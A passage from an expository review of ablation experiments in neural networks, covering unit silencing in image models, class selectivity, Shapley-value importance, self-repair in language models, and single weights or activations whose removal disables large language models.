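| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
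|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last two rows test whether the 20 units are necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Without them, the network could hardly tell ski resorts from other places. When only those 20 were left in the layer, it did so almost as well as before but lost nearly all its ability to recognise other scenes. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on held-out images, so quirks of the test set could not have influenced the ranking. They repeated the procedure for all 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 units reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

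A small, carefully chosen change to the pixels of a ski resort photograph can make the classifier label it a bedroom. Bau and colleagues found that such an attack lowered the activations of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of the units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class or the false one.

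They also silenced units in image generators, networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. In a generator trained on photographs of churches, silencing the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, measured over 10,000 generated images, and left other objects unchanged. Where a tree had covered part of a building, the generator now drew the walls and windows behind it. Almost half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to drawing trees.

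Bau and colleagues also tested the opposite fault in a generator by forcing 20 door units to a high activation at a chosen position. A door of suitable size and style appeared when the position was on a building, most easily where there had been a window, but almost never when it was in the sky or on a tree. The door units are therefore sufficient to produce a door only in a suitable context, and later layers must combine their activations with information about the surroundings. Silencing the units could not have revealed this dependence, because it only shows what happens where the generator would have produced a door anyway.

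### How strong the evidence is

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that single units represent human concepts. In his view, a part of a network represents a concept only if it activates when the concept is present, and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He argues that the usual evidence for both conditions is weak.

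On the first condition, he objects that researchers accept an IoU of just 0.04 as a match, and that even the best examples reach only about 0.3. The threshold is lenient. If a concept and a unit's active region each cover 1% of all image positions, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the active region lies on the concept, though that is eight times what chance would give. The score is harder to interpret for concepts that cover large areas. If sky fills 20% of all positions, a unit active on 1% of them can't score above 0.05, even if it is active only on sky.

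On the second condition, Freiesleben notes that the class losses found by Zhou and colleagues average about 8%, and he regards the 50-point loss for waterfalls as an extreme case. The bed and waterfall units therefore exaggerate how much a class depends on a single unit. A typical unit contributes to recognising a class, but the network can usually recognise most images of that class without it.

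Small individual losses may also mean that several units perform the same function. Freiesleben mentions a ResNet in which up to 37 units match "airplane", and he expects that removing all of them would reduce the detection of airplanes only slightly. Other results make this doubtful. When Zhou and colleagues removed the units that most affected a class, one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five units and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random sets of units made a negligible difference. However, they chose those units by their measured effect, and removing units chosen by concept label might do less harm. Bau and colleagues did choose by label in the church generator, where removing 20 tree units halved the area of trees. Removing all the airplane units from a classifier would settle the question for that network.

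### Changing selectivity during training

Silencing a unit shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make this point about all the earlier ablation studies. They also warn that redundancy among units can make the results of such studies misleading. They cite a study by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity looked unhelpful when the researchers silenced single units but beneficial when they silenced many.

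Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity while the network was learning. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy. They added a second term:

training loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity).

Selectivity is averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. If α is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive α makes training increase it. If α is 0, training is normal.

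In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was only 0.12, and accuracy was about the same as after normal training. Reducing selectivity further lowered accuracy by increasing amounts. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, removing 60% of the selectivity had no effect on accuracy, and removing 95% lowered it by about 2 points. In the ResNet-18, even the smallest increase in selectivity tested reduced accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

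These results show that high class selectivity isn't necessary for good image classification, and that increasing it doesn't help. They are consistent with the finding that a normally trained network relies on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, because training can produce a good classifier without highly selective units even though that network came to use one.

A network could also have reduced the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, so that each unit responded to many classes while some mixture still responded to only one. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. The bed unit and the ski resort units come from last convolutional layers, so the evidence that networks can do without class selectivity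 is weakest in the layers where ablation had found the clearest examples of it.

Class selectivity is also only one kind of selectivity. Morcos and colleagues had cautioned that their results might not extend to units that respond to features rather than classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study that supports this caution, in which Ukita found that silencing units tuned to edges of a particular orientation did more harm than silencing more weakly tuned ones.

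Ordinary training produces many class-selective units, which is puzzling if networks don't need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* by following a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle parts but stayed high in the last part.

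They then silenced units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In most of the early and middle parts of the network, this did more damage in the first epochs than later. Silencing units in random order did about equal damage at every stage, and in these parts it was always more harmful than silencing the selective units. The selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last part of the network, where this held throughout training. Depth therefore explains some of the dispute, since Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues took their most striking examples from the last convolutional layer.

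Ranadive and colleagues also suppressed selectivity in the early and middle parts of the network with a strong penalty (α = −20). Applying it from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but after a delay of even one epoch, the network did almost as well as a normal one. They infer that selective units help the network begin learning and that those left at the end of training are largely remnants of this early phase. They suspect that the layers at first act almost like a single simple layer, so later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones.

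The timing result may not be due to selectivity alone, because a strong penalty at the start of training could disrupt learning for other reasons. At a selectivity of 0.35, the penalty would be 20 × 0.35 = 7. The cross-entropy of a network that guesses evenly among a thousand classes is about 6.9, so the penalty would influence the first weight changes as much as the task. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property of the units would show how much of the harm is specific to selectivity.

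### Class-specific neurons in an audio model

Researchers have now asked the same question about models that learn without class labels. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) studied an audio transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of sound recordings. It has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden neurons each, and a neuron here is a single hidden unit, not a feature map. To classify sounds, they trained a simple classifier on the model's output.

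They measured selectivity by how often a neuron is active, not how strongly. For each class c, they took the share of recordings in which the neuron's activation is above zero, then divided these shares by their sum to give proportions p_c. The score is the entropy of the proportions:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

A neuron that is active equally often for ten classes has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3, and one active for a single class has an entropy of 0. Kawamura and colleagues discarded the least active neurons, kept the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, and then selected those that were active most often for a given class.

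For the ablation, they chose neurons that two classes shared and set their outputs to zero. As a control, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen neurons:

| Recordings | Neurons silenced | Effect of silencing class-specific neurons | Effect of silencing random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,438 clips of acted emotional speech | 22 shared by anger and happiness | Lower accuracy on anger and happiness, minor changes elsewhere | Smaller changes, scattered over the classes |
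| 1,000 clips of music in ten genres | 26 shared by classical and jazz | Higher accuracy on country and pop | No change |

In the speech model, silencing 22 of 36,864 neurons (0.06%) mainly impaired recognition of the two emotions for which those neurons were active. This selective deficit supports the claim that they help recognise those emotions. The music result is harder to interpret, because the undamaged model classified every classical and jazz clip correctly, and the effect Kawamura and colleagues describe is an improvement on country and pop. They suggest that the model had misclassified some clips in those genres because it relied too heavily on the silenced neurons. If so, the neurons did affect its decisions, but it didn't clearly need them to recognise classical music or jazz.

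The design limits this comparison in two ways. The selection favoured neurons that are often active, and silencing a rarely active neuron changes little in any case, so random neurons that are active as often as the selected ones would make a fairer control. The ablation also left most of the class-specific neurons in place. The model had on average about 70 of them per class for the music and 172 for the emotional speech, so a small effect doesn't show that such neurons are unimportant as a group.

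### What a class-by-class damage profile adds

A damage profile lists the loss of accuracy for every class after silencing a unit. If the classes are equal in size, the drop in overall accuracy is just the average of these losses, so very different profiles can lie behind similar scores. The small digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, with 20 units in its first hidden layer, provides some examples:

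| Silenced unit | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Where the damage falls |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Over 80 points on each of 1, 4, 7 and 9; about 30 on 6 and 8; under 10 on the rest |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little damage anywhere |

Units 19 and 20 have almost equal overall importance scores, but only unit 19 is specific to one digit. The profile also shows that unit 12, which has a very high overall score, contributes a great deal to recognising four of the digits but little to recognising four others.

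Unit 6 was one of four units whose removal hardly affected accuracy, and the incoming weights of all four had barely changed during training. Across 400 units from 20 networks, Meyes and colleagues found that the more a unit's weights had changed, the more accuracy the network generally lost without it. Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship for whole layers.

The damaged classes often have something in common, which can suggest what the unit responds to. Youth hostels and bedrooms both contain beds, and waterfalls, fountains and hot springs all contain water. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) ask researchers to turn such intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For a unit that seems to respond to beds, one hypothesis is that silencing it will make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms when the bed is in view, but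 not when the photograph shows only the wardrobe and the window. If the network gets equally worse on both kinds of photograph, the unit probably responds to something else about bedrooms.

This example also shows that a class-by-class profile may be too coarse. Meyes and colleagues arranged the test digits on a map that places similar images close together. After they silenced unit 20, most of the newly misclassified digits within a class lay near each other. The unit therefore seems to matter for certain ways of writing a digit, which an average over the whole class would hide.

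Profiles can mislead when some classes are fragile. A youth hostel looks much like a bedroom or a hotel room, so a small disturbance from any unit may change the classifier's answer. Such a class would show losses in the profiles of many units unrelated to beds. Subtracting the layer's average profile would remove these shared losses and leave the damage particular to one unit.

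## Silencing several units together

Silencing one unit at a time can miss how units act together, as two simple functions show. Suppose a network has two units, a and b, each with an activation of 1, and silencing a unit sets its activation to 0. If the network outputs max(a, b), the larger of the two values, silencing one unit changes nothing, but silencing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If it outputs min(a, b), the smaller value, silencing either unit alone lowers the output to 0.

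| Output | Drop without a | Drop without b | Drop without both | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Silencing one unit at a time gives both units a score of 0 with max and 1 with min, although the two units together produce an output of 1 in both cases. The units are redundant with max because either can produce that output alone, while with min both must be active.

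Subtracting the two single drops from the joint drop distinguishes these cases. The result is 1 for max, −1 for min, and 0 for two units whose contributions add up. In the digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, silencing a pair of units often did more harm than the two single faults added together, which indicates redundancy. But a network with 17,216 feature maps has about 148 million pairs, and testing pairs can still miss a contribution that three units share.

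Restoring units reveals redundancy with fewer tests. If both units are silenced at the start, restoring either one brings max(a, b) back to 1 but leaves min(a, b) at 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats max as an OR gate and min as an AND gate. It proves that corrupting parts of a normal run cannot recover a complete OR gate, and that restoring parts of a corrupted run cannot recover a complete AND gate. Most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour only corrupt parts of a normal run, so they miss redundant components.

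### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among its members. In a network, all units start silenced and are restored one at a time. A unit's Shapley value is the average improvement in performance when it is restored, taken over all possible orders. With max(a, b), restoring the first unit raises the output from 0 to 1 and restoring the second adds nothing. With min(a, b), the output rises only when the second unit is restored. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 in both cases. The Shapley value therefore detects redundant units that single faults miss, but it doesn't distinguish them from units that depend on each other.

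For a set N of n units, let V(S) be the network's performance when only the units in S are working. The Shapley value of unit i is

φ_i = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Exact computation needs the performance of every possible subset. Twenty units have about a million subsets, but 17,216 feature maps have 2^17,216, a number with more than 5,000 digits.

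Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated the values by sampling. They silenced a feature map by fixing it at its average output, and removed feature maps one by one in random orders. Two shortcuts made this affordable:

- They abandoned an order once the network's accuracy had collapsed, because further removals could hardly change it.
- They kept a confidence interval for each feature map's value and went on sampling only those that might or might not belong to the top 100. On a small network this cut the number of samples by a factor of about 11.

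Even so, the calculation for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 feature maps, took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Very few feature maps were critical. Removing the 10 with the highest values reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random feature maps had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou then used accuracy on a single class as the performance measure, and excluded the 20% of feature maps that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of the four classes they report (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 remaining feature maps greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left overall accuracy intact. One of the top feature maps for dumbbells responds to the shape of a dumbbell, and another responds to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

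In these class tests, the Shapley ranking identified critical feature maps better than rankings by the size of a feature map's weights, the strength of its response, or the damage from silencing it alone. It also did better than conductance, a gradient-based score that took about as long to compute. Removing the top 10 feature maps for carousels reduced accuracy on that class to 20% with the Shapley ranking and 64% with conductance, a difference of 11 images, since each class had only 25 test images. In the test of overall accuracy, which used 25,000 images, reducing the network to chance took twice as many removals with conductance as with the Shapley ranking.

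The advantage over single faults is probably smaller for redundant units than the max example suggests. Removing about 10% of the feature maps at random destroys the accuracy of Inception-v3, so removing one more map can only affect accuracy while at least 90% of them still work. Within that range, a particular map's backup is already missing about 5% of the time on average, compared with half the time for max(a, b). A feature map with a perfect backup would therefore still get a low score.

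### Removing units in order of their selectivity

Cumulative ablation, which silences more and more units, takes less compute. Morcos and colleagues silenced units in random order, but experimenters can also rank them by a score. If the score reflects importance, silencing the highest-ranked units first should do more harm than silencing units at random, and silencing the lowest-ranked first should do less.

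Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used this method to re-examine Morcos and colleagues' claim that selective units are not especially important. They trained 35 to 50 copies of each network, all without convolutions, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They ranked hidden neurons by mutual information with the class and by their own measure of selectivity, which is high if a neuron's outputs for one class differ greatly from its outputs overall.

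When all the neurons of a digit network were ranked together, silencing those with the least information about the class did more harm than silencing neurons at random, in agreement with Morcos and colleagues. Ranking each layer separately gave the opposite result in networks with ReLU, where the informative and selective neurons were generally more important. The results were less clear for networks with another activation function or with batch normalization, a common way of rescaling activations during training.

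Both results can be true because early neurons score lower but matter more, as in the networks of Morcos and colleagues. The network depends on their general features, while many later neurons are redundant. Silencing neurons in the order of a whole-network ranking therefore removes almost all of the first layer before any of the second. Leavitt and Morcos later described this study as a contrast between silencing single units and silencing many. But the conclusion changed because of ranking each layer separately, since cumulative ablation across the whole network had led to the same conclusion as the single faults.

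The same experiments show how much redundancy a layer can contain. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 neurons, Amjad and colleagues had to silence about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons before the network lost its ability to classify, though 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. Silencing any one of them would have had almost no visible effect, even though the network can't classify anything without this layer.

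Scores based on a neuron's activation have the opposite weakness. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, two units are each on or off at random, and the correct class is 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, so both get a score of zero. A single fault that silenced either unit would reveal its importance, because the network could then only guess.

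### How self-repair hides a contribution

When a network computes max(a, b), silencing unit a does not change unit b's activation. In language models, however, later components can change their output when an earlier one is silenced.

Measuring this self-repair depends on the skip connections. Each attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. After the last block, the model rescales the total and converts it into one score, or logit, for every possible next token. Since the total is a sum, researchers can calculate how much a component's own output adds to the logit of a particular token. This is its direct effect. They then silence the component, let everything after it respond, and compare:

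self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If nothing else changed, silencing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for such responses in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total damage was smaller than the lost direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since a missing layer might also disrupt later ones.

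Two kinds of later component partly compensated for the loss. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than it had in the undamaged model, as layer 20 did when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

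Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as a general explanation. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails, but they didn't test this.

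Removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore silenced single heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for several of their models. Self-repair appeared in many later layers across model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely. A model could barely compensate for losing a head on one token, then overcompensate on another and do better without it. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the effect was not clearly related to the damage from silencing them.

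Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final rescaling step. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the removal also makes the residual stream 2% shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, and the logit becomes about 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they regard this figure as rough.

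The size of this contribution depends on the fault model. They studied one head closely and looked at the tokens where it mattered most. Rescaling amplified the remaining logits on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Setting a head to zero can therefore produce some of the apparent repair, so they suggest avoiding it.

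Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what an earlier component wrote. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Silencing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP layer, but which neurons these were varied with the prompt.

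They also discuss a broader explanation, in which each layer takes the current state as a provisional answer and corrects the remaining errors. If one head fails to do its job, a later head that can do it takes over. This fits heads that act as backups in one task and do the same job in other text even when no earlier head has failed. It doesn't fit some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, because later heads don't seem to make up for their loss.

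### A response to damage, or a standing correction?

More recent work asks whether components respond specially to damage or simply do what they always do. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that a complete ablation can't distinguish these, because it tests only one level of damage. They varied the level in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and they scaled the true-or-false signal in those neurons by a dose λ. A dose of 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution E of each later component to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

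E(λ) = own + γλ.

As the signal is removed, the contribution of a backup that switches on after damage would stay flat at first and then rise. The contribution of a component that always opposes the signal would instead rise in a straight line. If its own contribution is −0.5 and γ is −1, the component contributes −1.5 in the normal model, −1 when the signal is halved and −0.5 when the signal is gone. An ordinary ablation would measure this as a repair of 1, even though no backup had switched on.

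Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition, and they reject Rushing and Nanda's view that it is unlikely to have a single explanation. Their evidence is strong for the components they tested, but they chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the results can't show how much of all self-repair works this way.

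Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition on a larger scale, between consecutive layers. In five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output on nearly every token of ordinary text. When they strengthened or weakened the earlier layer's output, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed that output, some layers began to supply part of it themselves. This opposition can't be the whole explanation of self-repair, because it is absent from GPT-2, where other researchers have repeatedly measured self-repair.

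One of those measurements separates the sources of repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some heads copy the right name from the sentence, and others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. Gupta and colleagues silenced the ten copying heads with the largest direct effects in GPT-2 XL and measured the gap between the logits of the two names. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of that gap. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, about a third of the repair, while changes in all other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 and rescaling for most of the remainder. The 0.51 might also include standing corrections, and varying the dose could test this.

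The amount of repair also depended on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing the same direct contribution from each. These are the results for the smallest and the largest, in logits:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repaired by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Remaining loss | −0.05 (a slight gain) | 0.38 |
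| Suppression in the undamaged model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Silencing the copying heads releases much more suppression in the small model, and the model's other attention heads also compensate for more of the remaining effect. An experimenter who looked only at the small model's output would conclude that the copying heads don't matter. The comparison covers one simple task, although a second model family showed the same trend.

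Self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that one head's self-repair increased steadily as a model was fine-tuned on this name task, then shifted abruptly.

### What a null result permits one to say

If silencing one unit leaves the output unchanged, the network didn't need that unit's normal contribution under the conditions tested, while everything else was working. This doesn't show that the unit was idle, or that the network could do without it after other damage. Silencing many units together may also do harm even when silencing each one alone does not. Inception-v3 lost no accuracy without 20 random feature maps, but removing about 1,700 at random destroyed its accuracy.

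Several different situations produce the same null result, and each calls for a different follow-up:

| Why nothing changed | Follow-up experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Another unit makes the same contribution | Silence both units | The output changes far more than the single faults predict |
| Later components compensate | Silence the unit and hold later components at their normal activations | The output changes |
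| The unit helps on some inputs and harms on others | Measure the fault effect for each input | Large effects with opposite signs |
| The replacement was close to the normal value | Substitute a clearly different value that the unit has on other inputs | The output changes |
| The unit contributes nothing | All of the above | No effect in any of them |

For a language model, calculating a component's direct effect on the output is a useful first check that takes little compute. A large direct effect suggests that other components are compensating if silencing the component has no measurable effect. A small direct effect is less informative, because the component may affect the output only through later components.

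The last row of the table is the hardest to establish, because a unit may have a backup that the experimenter did not silence, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Sometimes it can be established from the weights without injecting any fault. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero cannot affect the output.

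## Small faults that disable a language model

Some language models fail after a very small fault. Setting just one of a model's billions of weights to zero can leave it unable to write a sentence, and so can silencing three or four activations. By comparison, Ghorbani and Zou had to remove 30 feature maps from Inception-v3 before it did no better than chance.

Most of these faults are in the MLPs. In most current language models, an MLP first expands a token's list of numbers into a longer list of hidden-neuron activations, using two weight matrices called the gate projection and the up projection. A third matrix, the down projection, turns the hidden activations back into a short list, which the model adds to the residual stream. Each position in that short list is a channel. If h_j is the activation of hidden neuron j, and W_ij is the weight from neuron j to channel i, the MLP adds

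y_i = Σ_j W_ij h_j

to channel i.

### One weight among billions

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing a single weight, which it calls a super weight, can increase a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of its researchers' work, places the super weight of Llama-7B in the down projection of layer 2 (counting from zero), where it connects hidden neuron 7,003 to channel 3,968. Without this weight, the model can't produce meaningful text. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does only slight harm.

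Yu and colleagues found the weight in a single run of the undamaged model by looking for extreme values among the activations entering and leaving each down projection. In Llama-7B, the input spikes at h_7003 and the output at y_3968, so the weight is the one connecting those two positions. The output spike, called a super activation, appears whatever the prompt is. Skip connections carry it through the later layers, where it stays in the same channel at a constant size.

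Apple's list covers nine models, each with one to six super weights. The six in Phi-3-mini connect only two hidden neurons, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4, to the same three channels. Silencing those two neurons would therefore remove the contribution of all six weights.

### Large weights that do nothing

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using coordinates that they attribute to Yu and colleagues. They measured perplexity on encyclopedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing gives about 25%:

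| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

It is unclear where some of the coordinates came from, since Apple's list has no entry for Llama-3-8B and gives four super weights for OLMo-7B, not two. But the collapse is clear in all five models.

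A model can lose its fluency and keep some of its knowledge. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, yet it still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. Subramanian and colleagues counted the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, so the model only had to rank a few ready-made answers.

In five other models, they set the two largest weights in the down projections to zero, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the super-weight effect does not apply to all language models. The experiment doesn't establish that, because they chose the weights by size and did not look for activation spikes in those models. It does show that a large weight need not be critical. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B was harmless, even though they are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

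A spike may not be enough to identify a critical weight either. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages and found nine weight positions that produced the largest spikes on every passage. Apple lists only two super weights for that model. The spikes are consistent enough for a single run to find candidates, but only zeroing a candidate shows whether the model depends on it.

### Silencing a few activations in 21 models

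Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical activations instead of weights, in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They ran a model on a short passage from Wikipedia and recorded its activations.
2. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the passage's tokens and ran the model again, 100 times. Each "neuron" got a score equal to the average absolute change in its activation.
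3. They set the highest-scoring neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, until the perplexity of the passage had risen at least tenfold.

They then measured the damage on other text. These are some of their results on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia articles:

| Model | Neurons silenced | Normal perplexity | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
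| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The abstract combines two of these results when it describes a 72-billion-parameter model collapsing, "with perplexity increasing by up to 20 orders of magnitude". Gemma-7B's perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude, while that of the 72-billion-parameter model rose about 2,200-fold, or three orders of magnitude.

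The difference between a perplexity rise of three orders of magnitude and one of twenty is a poor measure of how much ability each model lost. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. A far higher figure means that the damaged model is very confident in wrong tokens. A perplexity of 101 is terrible for Qwen2.5-32B, but it is still equivalent to choosing evenly among about 100 of some 150,000 tokens. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise for this model, they didn't find a set of neurons large enough to cause it among the 1,000 top-ranked.

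Qin and colleagues also tested three of the largest models on seven benchmarks, and all three scored exactly zero on every one after the ablation. Random guessing would score about 25% on one of them, GPQA Diamond, because it offers four possible answers. The models scored zero because the researchers required a readable answer, so incoherent responses failed. On the code benchmark, they counted any response from which they could extract code, whether or not it worked. The scores therefore confirm that the models no longer wrote usable text, but they don't show whether any knowledge survived, as some did in OLMo-7B.

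### Four neurons that cover for one another

In two small models, Qin and colleagues silenced every possible combination of the four critical neurons. Perplexity changed as follows:

| Neurons silenced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

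In Llama-3.2-1B, the loss changes from silencing each of the four neurons alone add up to 0.09 per token. Silencing all four together raises the loss by 11.4, more than 100 times as much. The max(a, b) example showed the same pattern.

The results fit redundancy much better than the explanation Qin and colleagues give for the collapse, a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron's function depends on inputs from the others. In such a circuit, silencing one neuron should disable the rest and do serious harm by itself. But any one of the four neurons keeps Llama-3.2-1B working fairly well, though the backups are not always equally good. In Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity was 15.4 when one neuron was the only one left working, and 30.2 when another was.

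The test also shows that all four neurons belong in the set for these two models. For other models, the set may include neurons that contribute nothing, because the search adds neurons in order of their scores and never checks whether it could drop an earlier one. This is especially concerning for the models with 23, 28 or 45 critical neurons.

A model's critical neurons hardly depended on the text used to find them. In one 70-billion-parameter model, Qin and colleagues found the same three neurons with each of 16 passages in five languages. Silencing the seven neurons they had found in Llama-3.3-70B also ruined Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, so later training had not removed the dependence on these neurons.

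### What counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues describe the critical set in Qwen2.5-72B as three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion. The model has 80 layers with 29,568 hidden neurons each, or about 2.4 million, so the larger total can't refer to hidden neurons in the usual sense.

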